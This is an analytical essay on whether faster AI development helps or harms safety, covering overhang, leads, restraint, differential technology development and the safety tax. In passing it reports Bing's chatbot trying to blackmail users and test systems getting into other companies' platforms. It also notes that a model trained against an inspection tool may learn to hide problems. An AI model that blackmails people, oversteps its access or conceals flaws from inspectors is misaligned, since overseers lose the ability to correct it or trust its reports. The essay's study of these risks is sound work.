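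Defenders of speed have a harder time answering the point about running many copies, because it doesn't depend on a guess about thresholds. By 2025 some critics of the overhang argument thought there was already a large overhang, because a developer could run millions of copies of any model it trained and current learning methods were still very inefficient. Others debated how much unused ability remained in existing models, since better software around a model can sometimes bring out more ability without further training. If a large overhang already exists, speed has failed to prevent it, and more research could trigger a sudden jump.

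*If Anyone Builds It* also accuses Sam Altman of bad faith, because he cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to move quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. He could partly defend himself by saying that an overhang is unused computing power, and OpenAI means to use what it builds. But he argued in 2023 that AGI would be safer if it came before the world had so much computing power, and both OpenAI's rush and the demand set off by ChatGPT have helped create that computing power.

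### A lead to spend later

The argument that careful developers should go at full speed now and slow down when it matters most only works if they have a substantial lead. Alexander's example assumed a lead of two years. Second Thoughts found no clear leader between OpenAI and Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. A few months earlier, nearly all insiders had agreed that Anthropic was ahead, but then OpenAI released GPT-5.5, widely considered as good as Anthropic's best generally available model. The essay predicted that the two companies would keep overtaking each other. It put the gap between American and Chinese models at about eight months, longer than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

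The time available for slowing down depends on which companies count as careful. If OpenAI trusts only itself, it may have a few weeks, or no time at all. If it also trusts Anthropic and they slow down together, they may have eight months, provided that the other American companies don't overtake them. Slowing down together requires an agreement between rivals, and going faster does not obviously make one easier to reach.

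Second Thoughts also suggests that Chinese developers depend on American progress, because they use American models to generate training data and focus on what has worked in the United States. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too. That would strengthen the case for a pause and weaken the argument that a lead is worth saving because it can be used only once. The leaders could take some time for safety now and still have most of their lead afterwards.

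AI developers' leads might grow in future. Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos for their own research while most of the world could not, and such early access will matter more as AI does more of the work of building AI. This is the best reason to think that moving fast now could produce a lasting lead. However, that lead would come from the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, so the developer would have to slow down just when its own AI was making faster progress possible.

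Even a long lead protects people only if trailing developers don't act recklessly while the leader works on safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines that risk with a mathematical model of two rival states. Each state gradually learns about a dangerous technology and decides every round whether to use it or wait. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a shared disaster, especially if that state doesn't yet understand it well. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

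When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A lead is useful then, but the leader should not use it all up, because the danger rises when the laggard catches up. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard risks using technology it barely understands, and the leader may take more risks in response. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete with something safer. An eight-month lead over a bitter rival might create this second situation, because it would be long enough to make the rival desperate but too short to make it give up.

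The model treats the speed of research as fixed, so it can't show whether racing for a lead is wise, but it does show that a lead is not automatically a safety margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses a related model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. If companies behave similarly, leaders as evenly matched as OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to save up time for later.

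### An early warning

Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to blackmail its users in early 2023, and people laughed it off because nobody got hurt. Alexander imagined a stronger AI doing something nobody could laugh off, such as killing a few people with a drone. Talented people might then go into safety research, and competing laboratories might find it easier to agree to a truce. It would be much better for such an incident to happen years before AI became extremely dangerous than months before.

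But hurrying brings the danger forward as well as the warning. Suppose a model causes a frightening accident, and the extremely dangerous system is four generations later. People have four years to respond if each generation takes a year, but only one year if each takes three months. How quickly developers reached the first model doesn't change this. Moving faster before the accident helps only if it makes progress slower afterwards, either because no overhang remains or because the leading developers are far enough ahead to slow down. The early-warning argument therefore works only if at least one of the other two arguments does.

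The argument for getting a warning early also stops supporting speed once the warning has come, since the purpose was to have more time afterward. OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported test versions of their systems getting into other companies' platforms. A defender of speed who thinks those incidents were not frightening enough should say in advance what would be. Otherwise developers can dismiss each accident in turn and keep going. Even an unmistakable warning is useful only if governments and companies act on it.

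### Alexander's three conditions

Alexander thought that giving up time now for time later could be worthwhile if hurrying did gain the extra time, if a little time later was worth a lot of time now, and if everyone involved did their part when the moment came. He was sceptical of all three conditions.

The conditions compound one another, as a rough formula shows. Let E be the years of preparation lost now by hurrying, L the years gained later if the plan works, v the number of early years that one late year is worth, and p the probability that everyone does their part. Hurrying is worthwhile only if p × v × L is greater than E.

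The evidence on leads and overhangs bears mainly on L. For a single leading company, L might be close to zero, in which case no value of v would be enough. For American developers acting together, it might be eight months. Safety researchers disagree about v, and Alexander reported that the ones he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The value of p depends on governments as well as companies, and governments might ignore a crisis or make it worse.

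Suppose hurrying loses three early years and gains eight months later, but the gain depends on everyone doing their part, which has an even chance of happening. Apart from the eight months, these numbers are invented. For hurrying to be worthwhile, a late year would have to be worth more than nine early ones, or more than eighteen if the chance were one in four.

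## The case that faster capabilities research leaves less time for safety

Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research behind a better chatbot also brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to work out how to control them. This is the usual reply to OpenAI's defenders, who can point out that GPT-3 hurt nobody. They can also argue that if AI becomes dangerous only at some later level of capability, a laboratory could sell harmless chatbots now and start being careful as it approached that level.

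He illustrated the lost time with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. In 2022 its forecasters expected superintelligence around 2043, which gave alignment researchers about twenty years. A year later, after OpenAI's advances, they expected it in 2031, which left eight.

OpenAI almost certainly did not bring superintelligence forward by the full twelve years. Alexander suspected the forecasters of overreacting, and a forecast can change even when the date of the event doesn't. If superintelligence was always going to arrive in 2031, ChatGPT gave people earlier warning without reducing the time they had. The forecasts can't show how much of the change came from faster progress and how much came from forecasters learning that superintelligence was already closer than they had thought.

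### How much time one advance uses up

Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023) that even a small advance in capabilities can be very harmful because progress compounds. It illustrated this by drawing AI progress as an exponential curve, with a line marking the first lethal AGI. A second curve, only slightly higher at the start, crossed the line much sooner.

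Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, objected in the comments under Conjecture's post that the "small" push on the graph represented between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe. He said that compounding on an exponential curve makes no difference to the date, and that an advance brings the dangerous system closer by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make it.

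If AI capability doubles every year and a laboratory suddenly makes its systems 10% more capable, those systems reach a level the field would have reached anyway in log₂(1.1) years, or about seven weeks. Every later milestone then arrives about seven weeks early, even though the absolute gap in capability keeps growing.

Faster-than-exponential growth, a possibility another commenter raised, would not make Conjecture's conclusion hold as long as the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. In that case, an advance lets the field skip part of the growth curve and saves exactly the time that part would have taken, whatever the shape of the rest. An advance shortens the remaining time by more than that only if it also changes something else, such as how much investors spend on the next one.

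Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Conjecture had criticised, replied under the post that making AI look a year more advanced might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer. Progress also depends on raising investment, improving chips, training people and building products, which all take time even if better AI speeds them up. Christiano offered the half-year figure as plausible but gave no data for it. A more detailed estimate in the same discussion, also a guess, was that capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of everything that shortens the time to dangerous AI.

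Using AI systems to do AI research could remove some of those delays. A laboratory could copy its AI researchers instead of spending years training new people, although it would still have to wait for chips. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, does not rule out jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity coming every week, or even every day. If that happened, risks would arrive much sooner than they otherwise would have.

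### How release pays for the next system

Capabilities research brings dangerous systems closer even if a laboratory keeps the results private. Releasing a system can bring them closer still. The developer spends the revenue on chips and researchers, and investors put in more money when they see that the system has customers. Rivals hurry to match it. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that a few months after OpenAI released its image generator, DALL-E, little-known start-ups had Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Developers can also use what users discover to train the next system.

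Conjecture thought this had already happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to work through a problem step by step. It said that for a few years, few people knew about the method outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model. Once the method became public, laboratories trained their models to use it, and the models became significantly more capable. Christiano doubted that the idea came from AI Dungeon. He thought it caught on as soon as models were capable enough to benefit, and that any delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI. If he is right, laboratories would soon have adopted the method even without those users.

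Far more money is going into AI than before. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By late September 2026 it was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gave a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which build many of the data centres, together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

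These figures are consistent with releases leading to more research, but they don't prove it. Better models attract both customers and investors, so revenue and spending could rise together even if neither affected the other. The four companies' planned spending is also more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so sales of ChatGPT and Claude can't be paying for most of it. Much of the money is a bet on what AI will earn later. Releases probably encourage that bet, but there is no way to know how much of the money would have been invested since 2022 without ChatGPT.

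In December 2022, Seo Sanghyeon suggested that restraining AI deployment would reduce funding, and so slow the improvement of the most capable systems. He was commenting on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a forum post that shared the essay *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). In the essay, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, urged people who fear AI to take the idea of slowing it down more seriously.

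Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, thought the connection was weak. Computing power had become cheaper mainly for other reasons, such as investment in video games and the use of less advanced AI. Much of DeepMind's value to Google came from products such as speech synthesis, which did not need a frontier model, and Google reportedly treated the laboratory as a long-term investment. Brundage also thought that companies could release systems more safely without stopping deployment or losing much, because the main obstacles were a lack of good ideas and of people to carry them out.

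Brundage warned several times that video games might stop being the main source of funding for better AI chips, and cited Nvidia's growing data centre revenue as a sign. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, so video games can no longer be the main source. Nvidia's customers also run many systems that are not at the frontier, so holding back only the strongest models might still have a modest effect on funding. But Brundage's best reason for expecting a small effect no longer holds. If releases do pay for research, a developer that counts the lessons from a release also has to consider how much it shortens the time left for safety work.

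### Would others have done it anyway?

A laboratory accused of leaving less time for safety can reply that someone else would soon have made the same advance. Christiano argued this about RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers and whose value to safety is disputed. He thought other methods worked nearly as well, and that the more useful RLHF became, the more certain it was that others would develop it. Conjecture answered that few researchers worked at the frontier and that they had faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher might not occur to the others. Market pressure is now strong, with new frontier models every few weeks, so Christiano's argument is more convincing today than it was in 2023.

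If a rival would soon make the same advance anyway, that is a reason to think that making it first does little harm but, as Shah pointed out, not a reason to make it. If the rival is a month behind, getting there first takes at most a month from the time left for safety work, but it also brings the benefits only a month sooner.

The small harms can also add up. Suppose five laboratories would all make the same advance within a few weeks of each other. Each can truthfully say that its own work hardly changed the date, but if all five stopped, the advance might not come for years. Conjecture similarly worried that if alignment researchers all excused their own small contributions to capabilities, those contributions would quickly add up.

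A laboratory might also argue that it has to compete because a rival that won would be less careful or have worse values. People who say this often assume that AI is an arms race, in which each side does better by building whatever the other side does. Grace used some simple games to question that. In her arms race, building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then added a 50% chance that any building destroys everything, which costs each side ten units. On average, you would get:

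| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If both are holding back, neither has a reason to start.

Whether AI is an arms race depends on how likely it is to destroy humanity. With Grace's payoffs, being the only one to build AI is worthwhile if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and building is never worthwhile if it is above 90%. But she made the payoffs up, and she acknowledged that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If extinction counted as 100 units instead of ten, being the only one to build would be worthwhile only if the chance of destruction were below about 8%. In a survey Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher put that chance at 5 to 10%. That range includes the 8% threshold, so the researcher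 can't easily tell from these payoffs whether AI is an arms race.

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) makes the same point with an example of two countries. In this example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a good reason to rush as well. But if it expects its rival to wait, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. So a country that assumes others will build dangerous AI anyway can help make that true. Carlsmith also warns that a government or company that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what others do.

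Going faster may be a mistake even when a rival is certain to race. In one of Grace's examples, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a rival puts all its effort into capabilities. A laboratory that does the same has an even chance of finishing first. One that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work helps the rival. Working only on safety is still the better choice in this example, because making the likely winner much safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. Grace said that her models were flawed and that other plausible settings give other answers, but they do show that a reckless rival isn't enough to justify speed.

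### When losing time would be worthwhile

Christiano also thought that an advance gives back some time later by reducing overhangs, and that this later time was much more valuable. He considered most of the safety community's work at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, although the average difference was smaller. As the danger approaches, people spend more on safety, and their research becomes more useful.

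Conjecture objected that there is no clear difference between reducing an overhang and discovering new capabilities sooner. Shah replied that this was Christiano's point, since discovering capabilities sooner is how the overhang shrinks. Reducing an overhang therefore means giving up early years in exchange for later ones, the same trade as in Alexander's three conditions.

Suppose an advance shortens the total time before dangerous AI by s years but lengthens the late stretch, when safety research is most useful, by g years. The early stretch must then shrink by s + g years. If a late year is worth w early ones, the advance gains w × g and loses s + g, so it is worthwhile only if:

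(w − 1) × g > s

In Christiano's example, the world loses one year now and gets half a year back later. The total time falls by half a year, so s and g are both 0.5, and the advance breaks even if a late year is worth two early ones. If an advance shortened the total by a full year and lengthened the late stretch by three months, a late year would have to be worth more than five early ones for a net gain. If a late year were worth ten early ones, an advance that shortened the total by a year would only have to lengthen the late stretch by about six weeks to break even.

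Six weeks is a short time, but the estimate depends on s, g and w, which nobody has measured. Christiano guessed that s was half the length of the advance. It could be higher now if releases attract more investment than he expected, or if AI systems do more of the research.

There is even less evidence about g. A researcher at AI Impacts replied to Christiano with preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. If that is generally true, g is zero, so an advance brings dangerous AI closer by its full length and no value of w is high enough. But the dataset was small, the researchers had not done rigorous statistics, and the technologies were mostly still improving exponentially. Progress might behave differently once easy improvements run low. If an advance attracts so much money that it speeds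 up the late stretch as well, g is negative.

The value of w depends on how useful both the early and the late years are. According to Astral Codex Ten, one alignment researcher told Alexander that the arguments for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. As today's models become more worth studying, the early years become more useful and w falls.

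Christiano made the best reply to Conjecture, but in 2023 he still didn't think it justified going faster. He thought it would probably have been better if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, since later progress would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond. But he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful at around the time of GPT-3, though it was still less harmful than people might guess. He allowed that he might be wrong if useful safety work only began with later systems. Conjecture replied that it agreed about the change and disagreed only slightly about the date, which it put at around GPT-2.

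Conjecture also saw a harm that Christiano's formula leaves out. It thought AI could have developed in other directions, some of them safer, until GPT-2 and GPT-3 made ever larger language models the dominant approach. The formula accounts only for how fast AI progresses. If Conjecture is right, an early advance can also commit everyone to a less safe direction, and extra time later won't necessarily undo that.

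Conjecture wanted an overwhelming case, not just a favourable estimate, before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of safety. Capabilities research brings money and prestige, so people will find plausible arguments for it whether or not those arguments are sound. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. Shah answered that where he had worked, people were more likely to feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger, and that alignment researchers had put more effort into arguments for caution. He may well be right about alignment researchers, but Conjecture's suspicion seems reasonable for the executives who decide what a frontier laboratory builds next, because they have investors to satisfy.

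### When restraint is feasible, and when it could do harm

If faster capabilities research leaves too little time for safety work, the obvious response is to slow it down. Grace thought people who feared AI had been too quick to dismiss this as impossible. Many of them assumed that a temporary delay was worthless. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. That ban may have been a terrible decision, but it shows that governments can hold back something valuable for decades. Restraining AI would probably be harder, because few of Grace's examples offered a country as much power over its rivals.

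Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, started from the fact that safety work takes time. He argued that anyone who admits humanity might need to slow AI down to survive, but refuses to consider doing so, has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" if a slowdown is needed. He thought the feasibility of slowing down depended mainly on who has to cooperate.

A single company can slow down on its own, either by using up a lead or by dropping out of the race to publish safety research, but its competitors keep going. Carlsmith was more hopeful about national regulation. A government could bar developers from starting the next stage until a neutral regulator had approved their evidence of safety, the way aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any.

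Restraint between rival countries is much harder. Chips are the easiest part to control, because the most advanced ones depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Better methods are much easier to hide than big data centres. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow the search for better methods, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

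Approving new systems safely under an international agreement would also be difficult. The United States might have to show inspectors its most valuable methods, and some inspectors might pass them to China. Every approved system could then help secret projects elsewhere. Carlsmith still thought a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for alignment research. He was much more doubtful about a pause lasting decades.

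A pause can also go on too long. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay must lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on whether one counts mainly the survival of civilisation or the lives of people alive today. He thought the first few years of research would easily achieve that, but later ones might not. He therefore disagreed with people who would restrain AI even if the risk were 1% or less, or who would wait for something like a proof of safety. He preferred standards that apply at each new stage of development, so that restraint can end when waiting no longer reduces the risk by enough.

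Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraining AI development was about power. To enforce a worldwide limit, governments might merge AI development into one project, or let one country become dominant enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Whoever ran such a project could abuse it. Under a looser arrangement, democracies might hold back while authoritarian countries catch up and perhaps gain a lasting military advantage. Carlsmith thought these dangers could sometimes make a particular form of restraint a mistake, even while there was still a serious risk of losing control of AI.

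## The case for choosing which capabilities to advance

Slowing all AI research would also delay the research that makes AI safer. Differential technology development is the idea of advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones. Someone who holds this view might oppose training a stronger general model this year but still want better tools for repairing insecure software as soon as possible.

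In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. Vaccines and antiviral drugs, for example, should come before new biological weapons. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent groups could develop it and no ban would be completely effective. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for destructive nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, since a single breach could wipe out humanity. But people can affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

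Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, discusses the whole passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that opposition to nuclear power has stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

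The idea of choosing which capabilities to advance does not automatically count against frontier research. When Bostrom introduced it in 2002, his list of technologies to promote included superintelligence. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would help them deal with other threats, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make those threats worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would classify work on it as risk-reducing.

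### Three kinds of risk-reducing technology

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a method for governments, funders and companies. They modeled it on climate policy, in which governments advanced low-emission technologies to replace more harmful ones. They present the method as a way to generate options, for use alongside other rules on innovation.

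For Sandbrink and colleagues, a risk-increasing technology either does gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk. The examples here are from a chapter by one of them, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | modifies the risky technology | carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant |
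| Defensive technology | protects against the risky technology without modifying it | encryption that quantum computers can't break |
| Substitute technology | provides similar benefits with less risk | clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

Sandberg's example of a defensive technology is the seat belt, but it arguably modifies the car and so could be a safety technology instead. Quantum-safe encryption is a clearer example because it doesn't change the quantum computer.

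For a protective technology to help, people also have to use it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code. Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed the locks for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros.

### When the approach is practical

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, choosing which capabilities to advance requires being able to predict what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. They found that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper, reached the same conclusion.

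Sandberg thinks prediction is easiest when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens.

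By deploying AI incrementally, starting with weaker models, a developer might also find out which abilities are dangerous while it can still avoid strengthening them. But it can act on what it learns only if it is willing to advance some abilities and hold back others.

Changing the timing can mean delaying the dangerous technology or speeding up the protective one. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, say that delay may be difficult unless one leader, or a handful of coordinating leaders, makes most of the progress. Frontier AI has only a handful of leaders, but they have coordinated very little so far.

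Speeding up protective work tends to meet less resistance, since researchers readily follow funding. Solar power is an encouraging precedent. Supporters who wanted a substitute for fossil fuels kept improving it while it was still uncompetitive, and the price of a solar module fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

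Protective projects also have the advantage of not needing everyone's agreement. If twenty funders each independently have a 5% chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A useful project can therefore get funded even if most funders wrongly reject it, but a dangerous project that a few funders mistake for a protective one has just as high a chance.

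### Proposals for AI

*Beyond Defensive Technology* credits defensive acceleration, or d/acc, to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down everything else. *Thinking Out Loud* compares the best argument for it to chess engines, which supposedly win more by avoiding mistakes than by attacking well. The argument is that if people manage the risks, the benefits should follow on their own.

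A technology built for defence can often be used for attack, which makes it difficult to advance defensive capabilities alone. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. General-purpose AI models are far from being restricted in this way.

Forethought, a research organisation, is more specific about which capabilities to hold back. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, it considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying, because this could lead to recursive self-improvement and turn a small lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else.

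Most proposals for an international AI project would give it control over all frontier training. Forethought would limit the project's monopoly to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and also aim at a dangerous capability, such as automating AI research, designing chips or engineering pathogens. Companies could still train other frontier systems. They might need permission for each large run, or the law might just forbid them to develop the dangerous capabilities.

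Forethought also wants governments to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, through grants, prizes or promises to buy it. Its examples include AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. It would like such systems to become superhuman in narrow fields, as AI already is at chess, before more general or more dangerous systems arrive. Rival countries could share many of the benefits, so they would have less reason to race.

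The hardest part would be separating AI that can do AI research from AI that is good at programming. A reader of the article doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between them. Forethought answers that governments enforce laws against financial fraud without listing every possible fraud. It expects enforcement to be manageable because few companies can afford the large training runs involved, and inspectors could work inside those companies.

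That would help with deliberate evasion, but less with unintended overlap between capabilities. A company could set out only to train a better programming assistant and end up with a better AI researcher. Forethought acknowledges that a list of banned capabilities might miss some dangerous ones, and that others might add a banned capability to a permitted model through further training. It presents the proposal as work in progress and thinks the benefits could be worth a small increase in danger.

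### The safety tax

The order of advances also affects how much safety work is necessary. The "safety tax" is the investment in safety that developers need to make to stay safe at a given level of capability. Most technologies, such as solar panels, have little effect on anyone's ability to make this investment. AI could have a larger effect because it might both do research and negotiate treaties.

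Suppose developers need one unit of safety results for every four units of capability results. If both kinds of research are equally productive, they have to spend 20% of their effort on safety. Now suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive. To keep the same ratio, developers would have to spend about 56% of their effort on safety. If the two multipliers were reversed, about 5% would be enough. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone might want to automate safety research first.

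In one version of this model, the tax peaks when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems are too limited to do the worst damage. By the time much stronger ones arrive, AI researchers may have worked out how to keep them safe. In between, AI might have automated much of capabilities research but not safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some support to that last point in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones.

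The position of the peak is a guess, and it depends on safety knowledge from one generation of AI remaining useful for the next. A new type of system could make much of that knowledge obsolete. But if there is a peak, tools that automate safety research or help rivals reach agreements have to arrive before it, because they would be much less valuable a few years later.

The productivity of safety research can also determine whether slowing down helps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models several rules for pacing AI development, including a ceiling on risk. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main version of the model, the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with full-speed development. Development then has to slow down so much that a lower monthly risk can add up to a higher total risk over the many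 extra months.

This result depends on the model's assumptions about how safety research works and how to compare risks, so it is not a general argument against pacing. It does suggest that pacing and better safety tools should be combined, because a delay is more useful when researchers can use it well.

### Four pieces of work

General gains in reasoning are the hardest to classify because the same improvement can help an attacker write malicious software, a defender repair the damage, and a laboratory design its next model. Bostrom called advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, except when responsible countries make them and extend their lead over potential enemies.

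*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a related argument with a simple model in which large organisations get new technology first and use it for defence, while small ones get it after a fixed delay and may use it to attack. If technology improves by a fraction g each year and the delay is T years, large organisations have (1 + g)ᵀ times the capability of small ones. Faster progress therefore increases the defenders' relative advantage, even if science produces more offensive technologies than defensive ones.

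For example, suppose capability doubles every year and attackers are six months behind. Defenders then have about 1.4 times the attackers' capability. If progress speeds up so that capability quadruples every year, defenders have twice the attackers' capability. But AI might give small groups of attackers immediate access to some of the capability they lack. If it gave them half, the defenders' advantage would be about 1.2 times at the slower speed and 1.3 times at the faster one. If it gave them all of it, defenders would have no advantage at either speed.

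The model is a reasonable argument for progress when the main danger is a small group of attackers. It does not cover the danger that a leading developer loses control of its own system, which a general gain in reasoning brings closer. Since such a gain also helps AI do AI research, it seems more sensible to assume it increases risk unless there is a specific reason not to.

A model that finds security flaws, released first to defenders, is a better candidate. It is equally useful for breaking in, so whether it protects anyone depends on who gets it and when. If attackers will have something as good in six months, the model can protect a system whose owner fixes the flaws in three. It does much less for a system that takes two years to update, and it may do harm if building it helped attackers get theirs sooner. Pachocki thinks there is currently a "narrow window" for using the best models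 to secure critical systems. Calling the model defensive is reasonable during that window, for owners who can make the repairs in time.

The classification best fits a tool that lets researchers inspect a model's internals. Sandberg counts monitoring tools as safety technologies, and a tool that reveals a dangerous tendency gives developers a chance to correct it. The findings might also help researchers build more capable models, but the tool's direct purpose is protective.

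How developers use the tool still matters. If they train a model until the tool stops finding problems, the model may learn to hide them. OpenAI tries to avoid a similar mistake by monitoring its models' written reasoning without directly training it to look acceptable. After a clean inspection, a company might also release a system it would otherwise have held back. *Thinking Out Loud* points out that large cars protect the people inside partly by shifting risk onto smaller cars. An inspection tool could likewise make a developer feel safer while the public takes on more risk.

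A forecasting tool does not fit neatly into any of the three protective classes, because it doesn't modify dangerous AI, block an attack or replace a risky product. Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a technology acts directly on the problem, but a forecasting tool reduces risk only if someone believes the forecast and acts on it. Forethought still has good reason to call forecasting helpful, since governments that see a dangerous capability coming can prepare for it.

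Forecasts could also make a race worse. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, states cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close rivals, which they might learn from a good forecast. The risk also depends on how developers build the tool. A narrow system that predicts elections and epidemics might be fairly safe. But if the best way to improve forecasting is to train a much stronger general model, calling it a "forecasting tool" hides a general gain in reasoning.

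### Objections to the labels

Sandberg concedes that differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because they are unpredictable and often have a complicated mix of good and bad effects. This is a serious concession because frontier models are general-purpose. Their developers can still choose which skills to emphasise, which safeguards to add and who gets access, but safeguards and access rules leave the underlying ability in place. Differential development is therefore easier to apply to specialised tools and to the use of existing models than to training a stronger general model.

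People can badly mispredict the effects even of technologies narrower than AI. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him his research had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it in developing a stealth bomber. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted it would make war impossible.

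*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explores a model in which nobody knows how risky a technology is until someone has invented it. In it, discovering every technology at once would be safe, and only some orders of discovery would be dangerous. If this model were accurate, people would struggle to choose a safe order in advance. Sandberg replies that prediction is often unreliable but not always impossible. Cryptographers know that powerful quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, and are working on replacements before such computers exist.

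Nielsen's objection is more basic, since he doubts that people agree on what counts as defensive in the first place. He gives five examples:

- The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can deter war, but it also lets a country devastate its enemy.
- A missile shield protects the country that has it, but may make that country more willing to strike first.
- Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments control them.
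- Vaccines save lives, but an army with a vaccine could spread a disease and deny protection to its enemies.
- Geoengineering might limit climate change, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon.

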